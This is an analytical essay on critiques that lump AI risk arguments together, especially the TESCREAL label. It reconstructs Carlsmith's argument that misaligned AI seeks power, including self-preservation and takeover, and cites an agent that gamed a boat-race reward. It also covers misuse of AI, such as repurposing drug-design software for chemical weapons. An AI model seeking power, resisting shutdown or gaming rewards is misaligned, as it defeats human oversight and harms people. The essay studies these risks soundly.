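# Which Inferences Hold When Critics Group AI Risk Arguments Together

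## Who groups AI risk arguments together, and what the separate arguments say

People warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) for different reasons. Some expect AI systems to act on goals that their makers never intended. Others worry that terrorists could use very capable AI systems, or that humans will slowly lose influence over the economy and the state. Critics often answer many of these positions at once, arguing that they belong together because they share founders, donors, or a picture of the future. Such a criticism is a grouping critique. It can be right about the group and still leave open whether a particular warning is true.

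The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former member of the movement Torres now attacks, published one of the best-known grouping critiques in Truthdig in June 2023. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* introduced readers to the word TESCREAL, which comes from a paper Torres was writing with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, and a "TESCREAList" is anyone with links to more than one of them. Transhumanism aims to re-engineer the human species with technology. Longtermism holds that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres says all seven share the hope that technology will bring abundance, immortality and a civilisation of "posthumans" spread among the stars.

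Torres then applied the word to two seemingly opposed camps, doomers and accelerationists. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe. An accelerationist thinks AI should be developed as fast as possible with little restriction. Torres's example of a doomer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Torres's example of an accelerationist is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. According to Torres, both men want the same technological utopia but disagree about whether the AI meant to create it will kill everyone first.

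If Torres is right about this, two people who share the same picture of a good future disagree about whether AGI would be deadly, so that picture cannot determine their answers.

Some evidence about what the two sides disagree on fits this reading. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze what guests on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They sorted the premises behind each opinion into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster about as final), they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired pessimists with optimists and looked for the root of each disagreement. Causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots and forecasts another 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Values made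 up 11%, which is below their share. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the language models had to infer many of the values because speakers often leave them unsaid. But the result is compatible with the two camps sharing many values, and most of the disagreements in the study had other roots.

Other critics group people differently. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that doomers and "boosters", who promote AI, are flip sides of the same coin. According to Voices of VR's summary of their book, this is because both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, put AI safety people, longtermists and many researchers who are still building AI at full speed into one faction of "doomsayers". They contrast this faction with "reformers", who work on present harms such as biased algorithms, and "warriors", who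 talk about national security.

Some critics also group safety research, which aims to keep AI under its builders' control, with capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Yudkowsky's history gives this grouping some support, since he set out to build AGI before he began warning against it. Transformer's *Book Review* calls his warnings about the power of AI "intoxicating" as well as alarming. Accelerationists group their opponents together too. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) treats slowing AI down as a kind of murder, on the grounds that faster progress would have saved lives. That charge applies equally to someone who fears extinction and someone who wants a hiring algorithm audited, if the audit causes delay.

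### Five arguments

People inside these groups hold at least five different arguments, and many of them accept some of the five and reject others.

**(a) Misaligned AI seeks power.** Alignment claims are about whether AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend, and what follows if they do not. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an AI agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game and rewarded for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored more points by going in circles, crashing and catching fire, than it would have by finishing the race. The goal the designers had specified was different from the one they wanted it to pursue.

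To get from a burning toy boat to a catastrophe takes several more steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set them out as six premises about the years up to 2070, and gave each a rough probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans. (65%)
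2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use. (40%)
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. (65%)
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
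6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Premises 3 and 4 are based on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Whatever goal a planning system has, money, computing power and staying switched on will help it achieve that goal.

The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022, but he never put much weight on the figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The argument's structure is more useful than the total. For instance, Carlsmith notes that the main arguments don't need a particular date, and that he chose 2070 so that readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. If we treat premise 1 as certain, and ask only what happens once such systems exist, his other numbers multiply to about 8%.

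Carlsmith also does not assume that AI will suddenly become much more capable, or that one system will repeatedly improve itself until it dominates the world. Other versions of the argument do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes rapid self-improvement as a step in its reconstruction of the case that misaligned AI is dangerous. Showing that no such "intelligence explosion" will happen would therefore weaken that version but leave Carlsmith's largely unaffected.

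In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne present an argument with only two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. This version is broad enough to cover some misuse of AI as well. They then list the ways humanity could survive. The science may prove too difficult, or the world may ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals may be harmless, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The list doesn't include anyone's biography or preferred utopia, although these may well affect how far one should trust a person's estimate of the odds.

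**(b) People misuse powerful AI.** The system here does what its user wants, and the user is the problem.

1. Some people want to kill on a very large scale.
2. AI will give them skills that only experts used to have.
3. Defences will not stop every attempt.
4. So at some point someone is likely to use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a system for designing medicines. Researchers showed that they could easily repurpose it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. The researchers were in control of the software throughout. A system that obeyed its user perfectly would make this danger worse, so solving the problem in argument (a) might do nothing about the one in argument (b). Hadshar notes that the British government listed misuse and loss of control separately when it planned its 2023 AI Safety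 Summit.

**(c) Human control erodes gradually.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe without villains or rebellious machines. Their six claims run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests today, and nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
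3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, people lose both kinds of hold on them.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when economic power buys political influence, which brings more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not be able to secure even their basic needs.

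Tax shows how this might work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. One funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has much less reason to do so, however well each AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also say that the process doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated bid for power by the machines. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes much the same distinction between a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover, and an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until a shock causes society to collapse.

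*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people, premise 3 would fail. Argument (b) could still hold, because a system able to help a poisoner may be far from able to replace a workforce.

**(d) Reducing extinction risk matters most because of future generations.** This is the longtermist argument, and its conclusion concerns priorities.

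1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live in the future.
2. Their lives matter as much as the lives of people alive now.
3. If humanity dies out, none of them will live, and that is a loss on the same scale as their number.
4. People today can make extinction at least slightly less likely.
5. So reducing the risk of extinction matters more than almost anything else they could do.

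In Truthdig, Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, meaning people who exist as computer programs. On that assumption, Bostrom values cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion human lives, or 10²⁰. The multiplication (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰) actually gives 10³⁰, but the error does not affect the argument, because both figures are so large that almost no ordinary good deed could match them. Torres considers this reasoning dangerous and fears that people who use it will neglect or harm those alive now for the sake of those who might one day exist.

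Premises 1 to 4 do not mention AI, so the argument applies equally to asteroids or engineered diseases. It supports working on AI only if someone adds (a), (b), (c) or another reason to think that AI could end humanity.

**(e) Safety-minded people should build AGI first.** People who both warn about AI and build it often reason along these lines.

1. Someone will build AGI, whether or not careful people take part.
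2. Whoever builds it first will have a large say in how things go.
3. Careful builders are more likely than careless ones to make it safe.
4. By joining in, careful builders do not speed up the race so much that they cancel the benefit.
5. So careful people should try to get there first.

Premise 4 seems the shakiest. Carlsmith points out that when incautious developers deploy risky systems, they pressure cautious ones to do the same or fall behind. That supports premise 1, but also gives some reason to doubt that a builder who joins the race will stay careful. Someone can accept all of (a) and conclude that nobody should build AGI, as Yudkowsky does for the present.

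### Which argument needs which premise

Critiques that group AI risk arguments together tend to target a few beliefs supposedly common to the whole debate. The table lists five. "Yes" means that the argument's conclusion no longer follows without the belief.

| Argument | AGI is near | Alignment is hard | Future people count heavily | A posthuman future is desirable | Being first helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
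| (a) Misaligned AI seeks power | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| (b) People misuse powerful AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| (c) Human control erodes gradually | No | No | No | No | No |
| (d) Extinction risk matters most | No | No | Yes | Only for the largest numbers | No |
| (e) Build AGI first | Yes, fairly near | Yes, but not too hard | No | No | Yes |

The "No" entries under "AGI is near" mark arguments about dangers that do not depend on when AGI arrives. A danger two centuries off is still less urgent than one due in five years, and many people who hold (a) also believe that AGI is close. But Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, is a conditional. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes it, the thesis concerns what follows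 if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". It can be true even in a century in which nobody builds one. Argument (e) does depend on the date, because if AGI is a hundred years away, nobody now has a race to win.

Argument (a) doesn't need a heavy weight on future people, because the permanent loss of power by everyone alive, perhaps followed by their deaths, is terrible enough on its own. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but he invites readers to use their own definition. Argument (d) needs digital people only for figures such as 10⁵², since a billion more years of ordinary human beings on Earth would already give it very large numbers.

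The entry for (e) under "Alignment is hard" is the strangest, because (e) works only if alignment is hard enough that careless builders would fail but easy enough that careful ones could succeed. If careless builders could manage it too, careful ones would have no special reason to hurry. Argument (a), however, gets stronger as alignment gets harder. Proof that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control would therefore ruin the case for building one first (e) and greatly strengthen the case for fearing one (a), yet most groupings of the debate put these two arguments together.

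Rows (b) and (c) contain no "Yes". The arguments in those rows have their own premises, about defences against attack and society's dependence on human work, which critics of the whole group rarely address.

### Claims, arguments and people

Suppose a motorist claims that the bridge north of town is closed. Her argument is that the council puts a "closed" sign at the turn-off when it shuts the bridge, and the sign is there now. One friend has just driven across, so he has a rebutting reason, which is a reason to think the claim is false. Another friend knows that teenagers moved the sign there last night. She has an undercutting reason, which means the sign no longer supports the claim, though the bridge may still be closed. A third friend says the motorist has always hated that road. His remark is about the motorist, and it bears on whether the bridge is closed only if the others are relying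 on her word rather than seeing the sign for themselves.

All three kinds of reply appear in the AI debate. Good evidence that very capable systems reliably keep to the goals their makers intend would be a rebutting reason against premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith himself gives an undercutting reason when he writes that the people he talks to most about these questions are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that he expects this to bias his thinking. This is a reason to trust his percentages less, but it is not evidence that AI is safer.

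He adds that his conclusion could be true even if some of his premises were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. Refuting one premise would defeat the argument as he wrote it, and he says he would then feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century. It would not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but that claim would have less support.

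Torres is hostile to Yudkowsky and Soares but accepts the step in (a) that frightens people most. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of their book for Truthdig, Torres accuses them of hiding a plan to replace humanity with posthumans, but agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default". Torres does not think anyone is close to building one. Torres also doubts that anyone could ever control it, and so wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt until the safety problem is solved. In the terms of the table, Torres rejects "AGI is near" and "a posthuman future is desirable", and holds that alignment is harder than Yudkowsky thinks.

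Dismissing a claim merely because of who first made it is the genetic fallacy, but it is just as lazy to dismiss every grouping critique by naming that fallacy. We can instead ask which cells of the table would change if a given critique succeeded. It could refute a belief at the top of a column, which would damage every argument marked "Yes" in that column. Or it could show that a "No" is mistaken because an argument depends on a belief that its defenders never mention.

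Torres's 2023 critique, read as an attack on the posthuman dream, applies to the fourth column, where only (d) relies on that dream, and only for its largest numbers. For the critique to apply to (a), Torres would have to show that people find Carlsmith's premises plausible only because they have the dream.

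## What makes several positions one group

Critics who treat several positions on AI as one group do so on at least four grounds, and each ground permits different conclusions. Similarly, an outsider can infer what Catholics believe from their shared creed, but not what cousins believe from their shared grandparents.

Positions have a common descent if they developed from the same earlier position. French and Romanian both come from Latin, which explains a lot about their vocabulary, but knowing French isn't enough to understand Romanian. Common descent supports conclusions about history, such as where an assumption came from. It is also a reason to check whether a later position kept that assumption, but it doesn't prove that the position did.

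Groups have overlapping membership when the same people belong to several of them. Ideas, jobs and money then pass easily between the groups. Membership in one group can also help predict membership in another, but often in one direction only. Suppose 90 of the 100 people on an old mailing list later join a forum with 10,000 members. Someone from the list has a 90% chance of being on the forum, but someone from the forum has less than a 1% chance of having been on the list.

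Some groups are defined by a shared belief. We can attribute that belief to every member, so an argument against it is an argument against something they all think, but their other conclusions may not depend on it.

Lastly, several things may form a group because they help explain the same event. Drought, wind and a dropped cigarette can together explain a forest fire without resembling each other. Grouping them this way supports conclusions about what caused the fire and what to change to prevent the next one.

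Torres uses all four grounds for TESCREAL. In Truthdig, Torres described the seven ideologies as a single entity extended across time, each growing out of earlier ones, and compared them to suburbs that have sprawled into each other. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, an undated defence that Torres wrote after publishing a paper with Gebru in 2024, traces the whole bundle to Extropianism, the first organised libertarian form of transhumanism. Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both took part in Extropianism. Yudkowsky later hired Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

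These facts about founders and offices are good evidence of descent and overlap among the seven movements, so it is unsurprising when an idea turns up in several of them. They are weak evidence about someone who joined one of the movements last year. A founder's own words can also go out of date. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Torres's view that transhumanism is the core of the bundle, and illustrates singularitarianism with a line Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, that the singularity is good and "we should help make it happen". Yudkowsky now campaigns for a halt to AI research.

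Two of the seven ideologies are in the acronym largely because of their history rather than what anyone believes today. Torres calls Extropianism mostly defunct and includes it because it shaped the others. Torres includes Effective Altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, mainly because longtermism grew out of it. The acronym therefore covers an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets mainly because some other effective altruists went on to develop longtermism.

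The explanatory ground concerns the race to build AGI. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres argues that the race emerged from this movement and that the framework identifies its root causes. In the later defence, Torres challenges critics to recount the history of the race without mentioning all seven ideologies. If nobody can, it would follow that the seven helped to cause the race, which is an interesting historical claim, but not that the people now taking part in it hold the seven views. In a note on the 2024 paper, Globaia makes this point in the paper's favour, saying that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies and that the paper is about what drives the race.

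Helping to explain the race can't be enough to put something in the acronym, either. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and traces the Silicon Valley worldview further back to capitalism. The profit motive and capitalism both belong in a full explanation of the race, but neither has a letter in the acronym.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres's 2023 article defines "TESCREAList" in two ways. Near the beginning, the term means someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle". Near the end, it means anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", and the examples include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. The later defence adds the condition that a person must endorse a "posthuman eschatology", which Torres defines as the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species.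 Torres notes that Gebru may see this differently.

The table applies the three rules to four people, three of them invented.

| Person | Linked to more than one | Endorses most or all | Must want a posthuman future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as Torres describes him | In | In | In |
| Effective altruist who funds malaria nets and is active on a Rationalist forum | In | Out | Out |
| Longtermist effective altruist who fears AI but rejects transhumanism | In | Out | Out |
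| Transhumanist with no tie to the other six | Out | Out | Not excluded |

Under the links rule, we can infer only that a member has two links. Torres, who has at least one as a former longtermist, doesn't say what counts as a link, so it could be a job, a grant or an old mailing list.

We can infer more from the most-or-all rule. If "most" means at least four of seven, any two members must share at least one view, but not necessarily more. Torres also says that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are just variations of transhumanism. If that's right, people will largely accept or reject the first four views together. Anyone who accepts all four is a member, whatever they think of Rationalism, Effective Altruism or longtermism, and anyone who rejects all four can't be, because only three views remain. In practice, this rule comes close to the posthuman rule.

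The posthuman rule supports the inference that a member wants posthumans to exist, which Torres's critique needs, but only because it defines members that way. Torres writes that all TESCREALists have more or less the same vision of the future. If the definition of a TESCREAList requires that vision, this claim cannot be evidence that Rationalists or effective altruists have it. How many of them meet the definition is still a factual question.

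Some of them fail this test. Torres says so, and no longer counts some effective altruists as part of the group. The test also excludes the third person in the table and anyone else who fears AI but doesn't want posthumans to exist. A critic who thinks these people are wrong about AI needs a different argument to show it. Even the people who remain in the group can disagree about how dangerous AI is, as Andreessen and Yudkowsky do.

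A critic could easily slip from one rule to another, using links to show how many powerful people belong to the group and then the posthuman rule to say what they believe. Torres has evidence of both the links and the beliefs for some famous people. The later defence opens with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley at which 17 guests, each modelled on a real person, describe the future they want. All of them hope for some posthuman future, but their plans differ. The guest modelled on the investor Peter Thiel wants an immortal biological body rather than a digital one, while others would be happy for AI to replace humanity altogether. Torres chose the guests, so the party doesn't show how common such hopes are among other people in the industry.

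### What a group holds and what its members hold

The fallacy of division is the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. For example, a choir can sing a chord even though no single singer can. Similarly, seven ideas can be popular in a movement even if no member believes all seven.

Suppose that, for each of the seven TESCREAL views, eight people in a group of ten accept it and two reject it. That makes 14 rejections in all. If six people reject one view each and the other four reject two each, nobody accepts all seven views, even though 80% of the group accepts each one.

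At the opposite extreme, the same 20% of people reject all seven views, and the other 80% accept all seven. If the views are independent, meaning that accepting some doesn't change how likely a person is to accept the others, about 21% (0.8⁷) accept all seven. We can't tell from the separate figures for each view which kind of group we have. We can be sure that someone accepts all seven only if more than six in seven people (about 86%) accept each view.

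The same group can look united or divided depending on the membership rule. In the independent case, 21% hold all seven views, about 97% hold at least four, and more than 99.9% hold at least two. A critic could correctly say that almost everyone holds most of the views, but a randomly chosen member would still have a one in five chance of rejecting a randomly chosen view.

The real views are not independent. Torres describes a chain in which a transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity, someone who believes in the Singularity probably expects digital posthumans to colonise space, and someone who expects that probably wants to use superintelligence to bring it about. This is plausible, but the uncertainty compounds with each step. If 80% of the people at each step go on to the next, only about 51% of the transhumanists reach the end.

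### Brennan's objection, and Hughes and Sennesh's

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), Brennan concedes that the label is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue about whether to pause AI only because both assume that human minds aren't unique, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is one of the most important technologies, and intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars.

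Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, criticise those in charge freely, and live under the same laws. We could call this "liberal democracy". Brennan complains that Torres rarely separates the premises behind a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it. An effective altruist may well accept the arguments for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism. Many people in tech, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

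People can certainly argue within a framework they don't accept. An atheist can debate two theologians about what God would have wanted.

The analogy also helps Torres, because most Republicans and Democrats do believe in voting. If the peasant guessed that a particular senator believed in it, the guess would usually be right. Whether a similar guess about someone in the AI debate would be reliable depends on how many participants personally believe the debate's background premises, and Brennan says only that exceptions are "not uncommon".

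Finding out is hard because people tend to leave such premises unsaid. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 42% of the value judgments implicit, compared with 9% of the claims about present facts. If AI researchers do share a dream of a posthuman future, they might not mention it when they argue about risk. But a critic who attributes that unstated dream to them is guessing, as were the language models that supplied the missing premises in the study. Koçak and colleagues warn that a speaker's stated reasoning may differ from their private reasoning.

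James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object on different grounds. The Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), on which both appeared, introduces Hughes as executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the critics of imagining a toxic bundle that a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes. They also say that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and they quote a blogger who complains that the label lets people condemn a whole group of ideas because of what one member thinks, which would be the fallacy of composition.

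Torres finds the charge of conspiracy theory laughable, and notes that Hughes and Sennesh had only a handful of social media posts to go on when they wrote their essay. Torres says the label is a descriptive claim about which ideologies gave rise to the Silicon Valley worldview. Torres has the stronger case here. People can be openly friends, share offices and publish manifestos without a secret plan, so describing those ties doesn't amount to alleging one.

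The point about progressive wings still holds despite the reply. Torres calls the core of the bundle a *libertarian* version of transhumanism, but the posthuman rule has no political condition. A socialist who wants everyone to have free access to life extension and mind uploading meets it as easily as a venture capitalist does. A critic can infer that both want posthumans, but not that both want low taxes or weak regulation.

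Torres answers Brennan more briefly, saying that the essay misunderstands the acronym. Elsewhere in the defence, Torres insists that the pair never claimed all TESCREALists were the same, and that the acronym is "a term of intellectual history". If the acronym is only that, Brennan's effective altruist is not a counterexample, because someone can reject transhumanism and still belong to a movement that transhumanists helped to start. But then we can draw only historical conclusions from the label, and can't use it to infer what this effective altruist hopes for. The label is also unusually pejorative for a historical term. Torres writes that the pair introduced it to describe people they see as dangerous and "deeply problematic", and treats the movement as a new form of eugenics.

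Others can trace the critics' own ideas to historical sources in the same way. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about secular religion to Christian debates from the early and mid-twentieth century about the coming of God's kingdom. Even if this history is correct, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres accept what either side in those debates believed, or that they are wrong about AI.

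Torres attributes the protests to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of people with a lot in common to exaggerate their remaining differences. In Torres's view, this explains even the hostility between Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Gil Verdon, whose worldviews differ on only one significant point. It may well explain some of the quarrels. But we can call a quarrel narcissistic only once we know that the difference is small, and we can't learn that from the protests, because people also protest when critics group them with someone they profoundly disagree with. A disagreement over a single point can also be profound, for example if the point is whether AI will kill everyone.

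Torres also imagines a map of ideologies, six feet by four, hanging on a wall. Up close, the seven ideologies are in different but overlapping places. From across the room, they merge into a single spot labelled "posthuman eschatology". Gebru and Torres are on the same map, more than five feet from that spot.

But people's positions on such a map depend on what we ask them. If we ask whether humanity should create posthumans, the map may look much as Torres says. If we ask whether a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill everyone by default, Torres moves next to Yudkowsky, since both say yes, and Andreessen moves to the far edge. Both maps can be accurate, but a reader who wants to know whether advanced AI is dangerous needs the second.

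### Surveys of how the beliefs cluster

A few studies have tested which views on AI risk people tend to hold together. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or published work. The 111 who replied (about 10%) rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

Field found two clusters of opinion on AI risk. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation also tend to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as a tool want AGI sooner than those who see it as an agent.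 So someone's answer to one of these questions gives some indication of their answers to the others.

Correlation between beliefs can be quite a weak clue that they form one group. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A good many respondents also don't fit neatly into either cluster. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These statements belong to opposite clusters, but the percentages add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention.

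Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a vivid warning about AGI and a magazine article that doesn't mention it. Opinions barely changed whichever text people read, which Field takes as evidence that the worldviews are coherent. But people with firmly held, unrelated opinions would probably react the same way.

The survey statement closest to the posthuman dream is that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. Overall, 57% agreed. Field reports that this belief barely correlates with the others, which counts against the view that concern about AI risk and sympathy for digital minds go together. However, people can care about the welfare of AIs without wanting to create a posthuman species. Field's claim that support was similar across professions also looks doubtful, since safety researchers averaged 4.29 on this question, compared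 with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry.

That gap could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, and all nine of their average scores match multiples of one-seventh after rounding, which suggests there were only seven of them. Most also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Seven people are too few to show what alignment researchers in general believe, let alone whether their beliefs form a bundle. Field also warns that progress in AI can make such surveys out of date within a few years. In this one, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

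*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) covers the American public, with a large national probability sample. Its authors used a statistical method that sorts people into classes according to their patterns of answers, and settled on four:

- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%)
- Extreme Alarm (29.1%)
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%)
- AI Ambivalent (10.6%)

The people in the Extreme Alarm class were the most worried about AI and trusted it least. They also rated all six driving hazards in the survey as more severe than any other class did, and reported more road rage. The researchers suggest that a general sensitivity to risk explains both sets of answers. If so, people can belong to the same class because they have similar temperaments, even if they share no founders, forums or vision of the future. Their views of AI driving, however, fell between those of other classes.

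This kind of study can describe patterns of belief among strangers, but it can't show why anyone holds those beliefs. The number of classes and their names depend partly on the researchers' choices. A survey class such as Extreme Alarm also differs from a movement because people don't join it and it holds no conferences.

Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and asked whether the same person could hold both. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. Dividing the positions into two opposing camps is therefore much more accurate for existential risk than for the other two topics, although almost a fifth of the existential-risk pairs were compatible.

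None of this work measures how many people hold the TESCREAL views, because none of it included questions about them. Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter on the defence guessed that the figure was 5–10% of adults there, and less than 20% of people who work for tech companies. Neither cited a survey. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask a random sample of those workers about all seven views and report how many held each view and each combination of views.

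## When the origin of a belief bears on its truth

Even if a survey established who holds the TESCREAL views and whom they learned them from, we would still have to ask whether that history counts against the views. A genealogical critique criticizes a belief by explaining where it came from. Philosophers have argued for about ninety years over when such critiques are fair, mostly in debates about God and morality.

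### The genetic fallacy

According to Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates it to the 1920s or 1930s. Cohen and Nagel described two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first, as early modern philosophers did when they worked out how "primitive" people must have founded the first government. The other is to think that the history of a science or an institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. The term now usually means judging a claim by where it came from, which is closer to the second mistake.

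Four years later, Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (how well the evidence supports it). In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Ward (2010) retells Reichenbach's example of a physicist who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another, as an orderly argument from the facts. Reichenbach thought that only the argument matters in deciding whether to accept the theorem, and left the theorem's discovery to psychologists and historians. He seems to have had a personal reason to insist on this. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he wrote his book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan, who tells this story, adds that if Reichenbach was right, nothing of philosophical interest follows from it.

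The textbook warning is right about many cases. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose her seat otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as losing donations over it wouldn't make it right. In the APA Blog's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls that Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and that the tobacco industry was quick to point this out when other countries considered one. This was a bad argument against the bans, because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

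But Boudry denies that arguments from origins are fallacious in general. At a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a cup, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages. They are moving it themselves, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. If the moving cup was your only evidence for ghosts, it would be silly to call this explanation irrelevant, even though it doesn't prove that there are no ghosts. Boudry thinks we can ignore the origin of a belief only when we have rock-solid independent evidence for it. Someone who can prove that there is no largest prime number needn't worry that she was drunk when she first came to believe it.

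The origin of a belief in ghosts can't affect whether ghosts exist, but it can affect how much reason we have to believe in them. The rest of the debate is about when it does and by how much.

### Klement's schemes

Klement works through the good arguments from origins one at a time, starting with two that support a belief.

If you believe a cat is on the mat because it is there, your belief is true. This argument is valid but nearly circular, because we can't know that the fact caused the belief without already knowing the fact. It is more useful to know that the belief came from a reliable process, one that produces far more true beliefs than false ones. Looking at the mat in daylight from a few feet away is such a process, and we can know that it's reliable without knowing where the cat is. The cause can also be another fact that makes the belief likely to be true, as when you think the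 cat is on the mat because you saw someone put its dinner there.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports his belief, so "you just believe that because you remember his name" would be an odd criticism.

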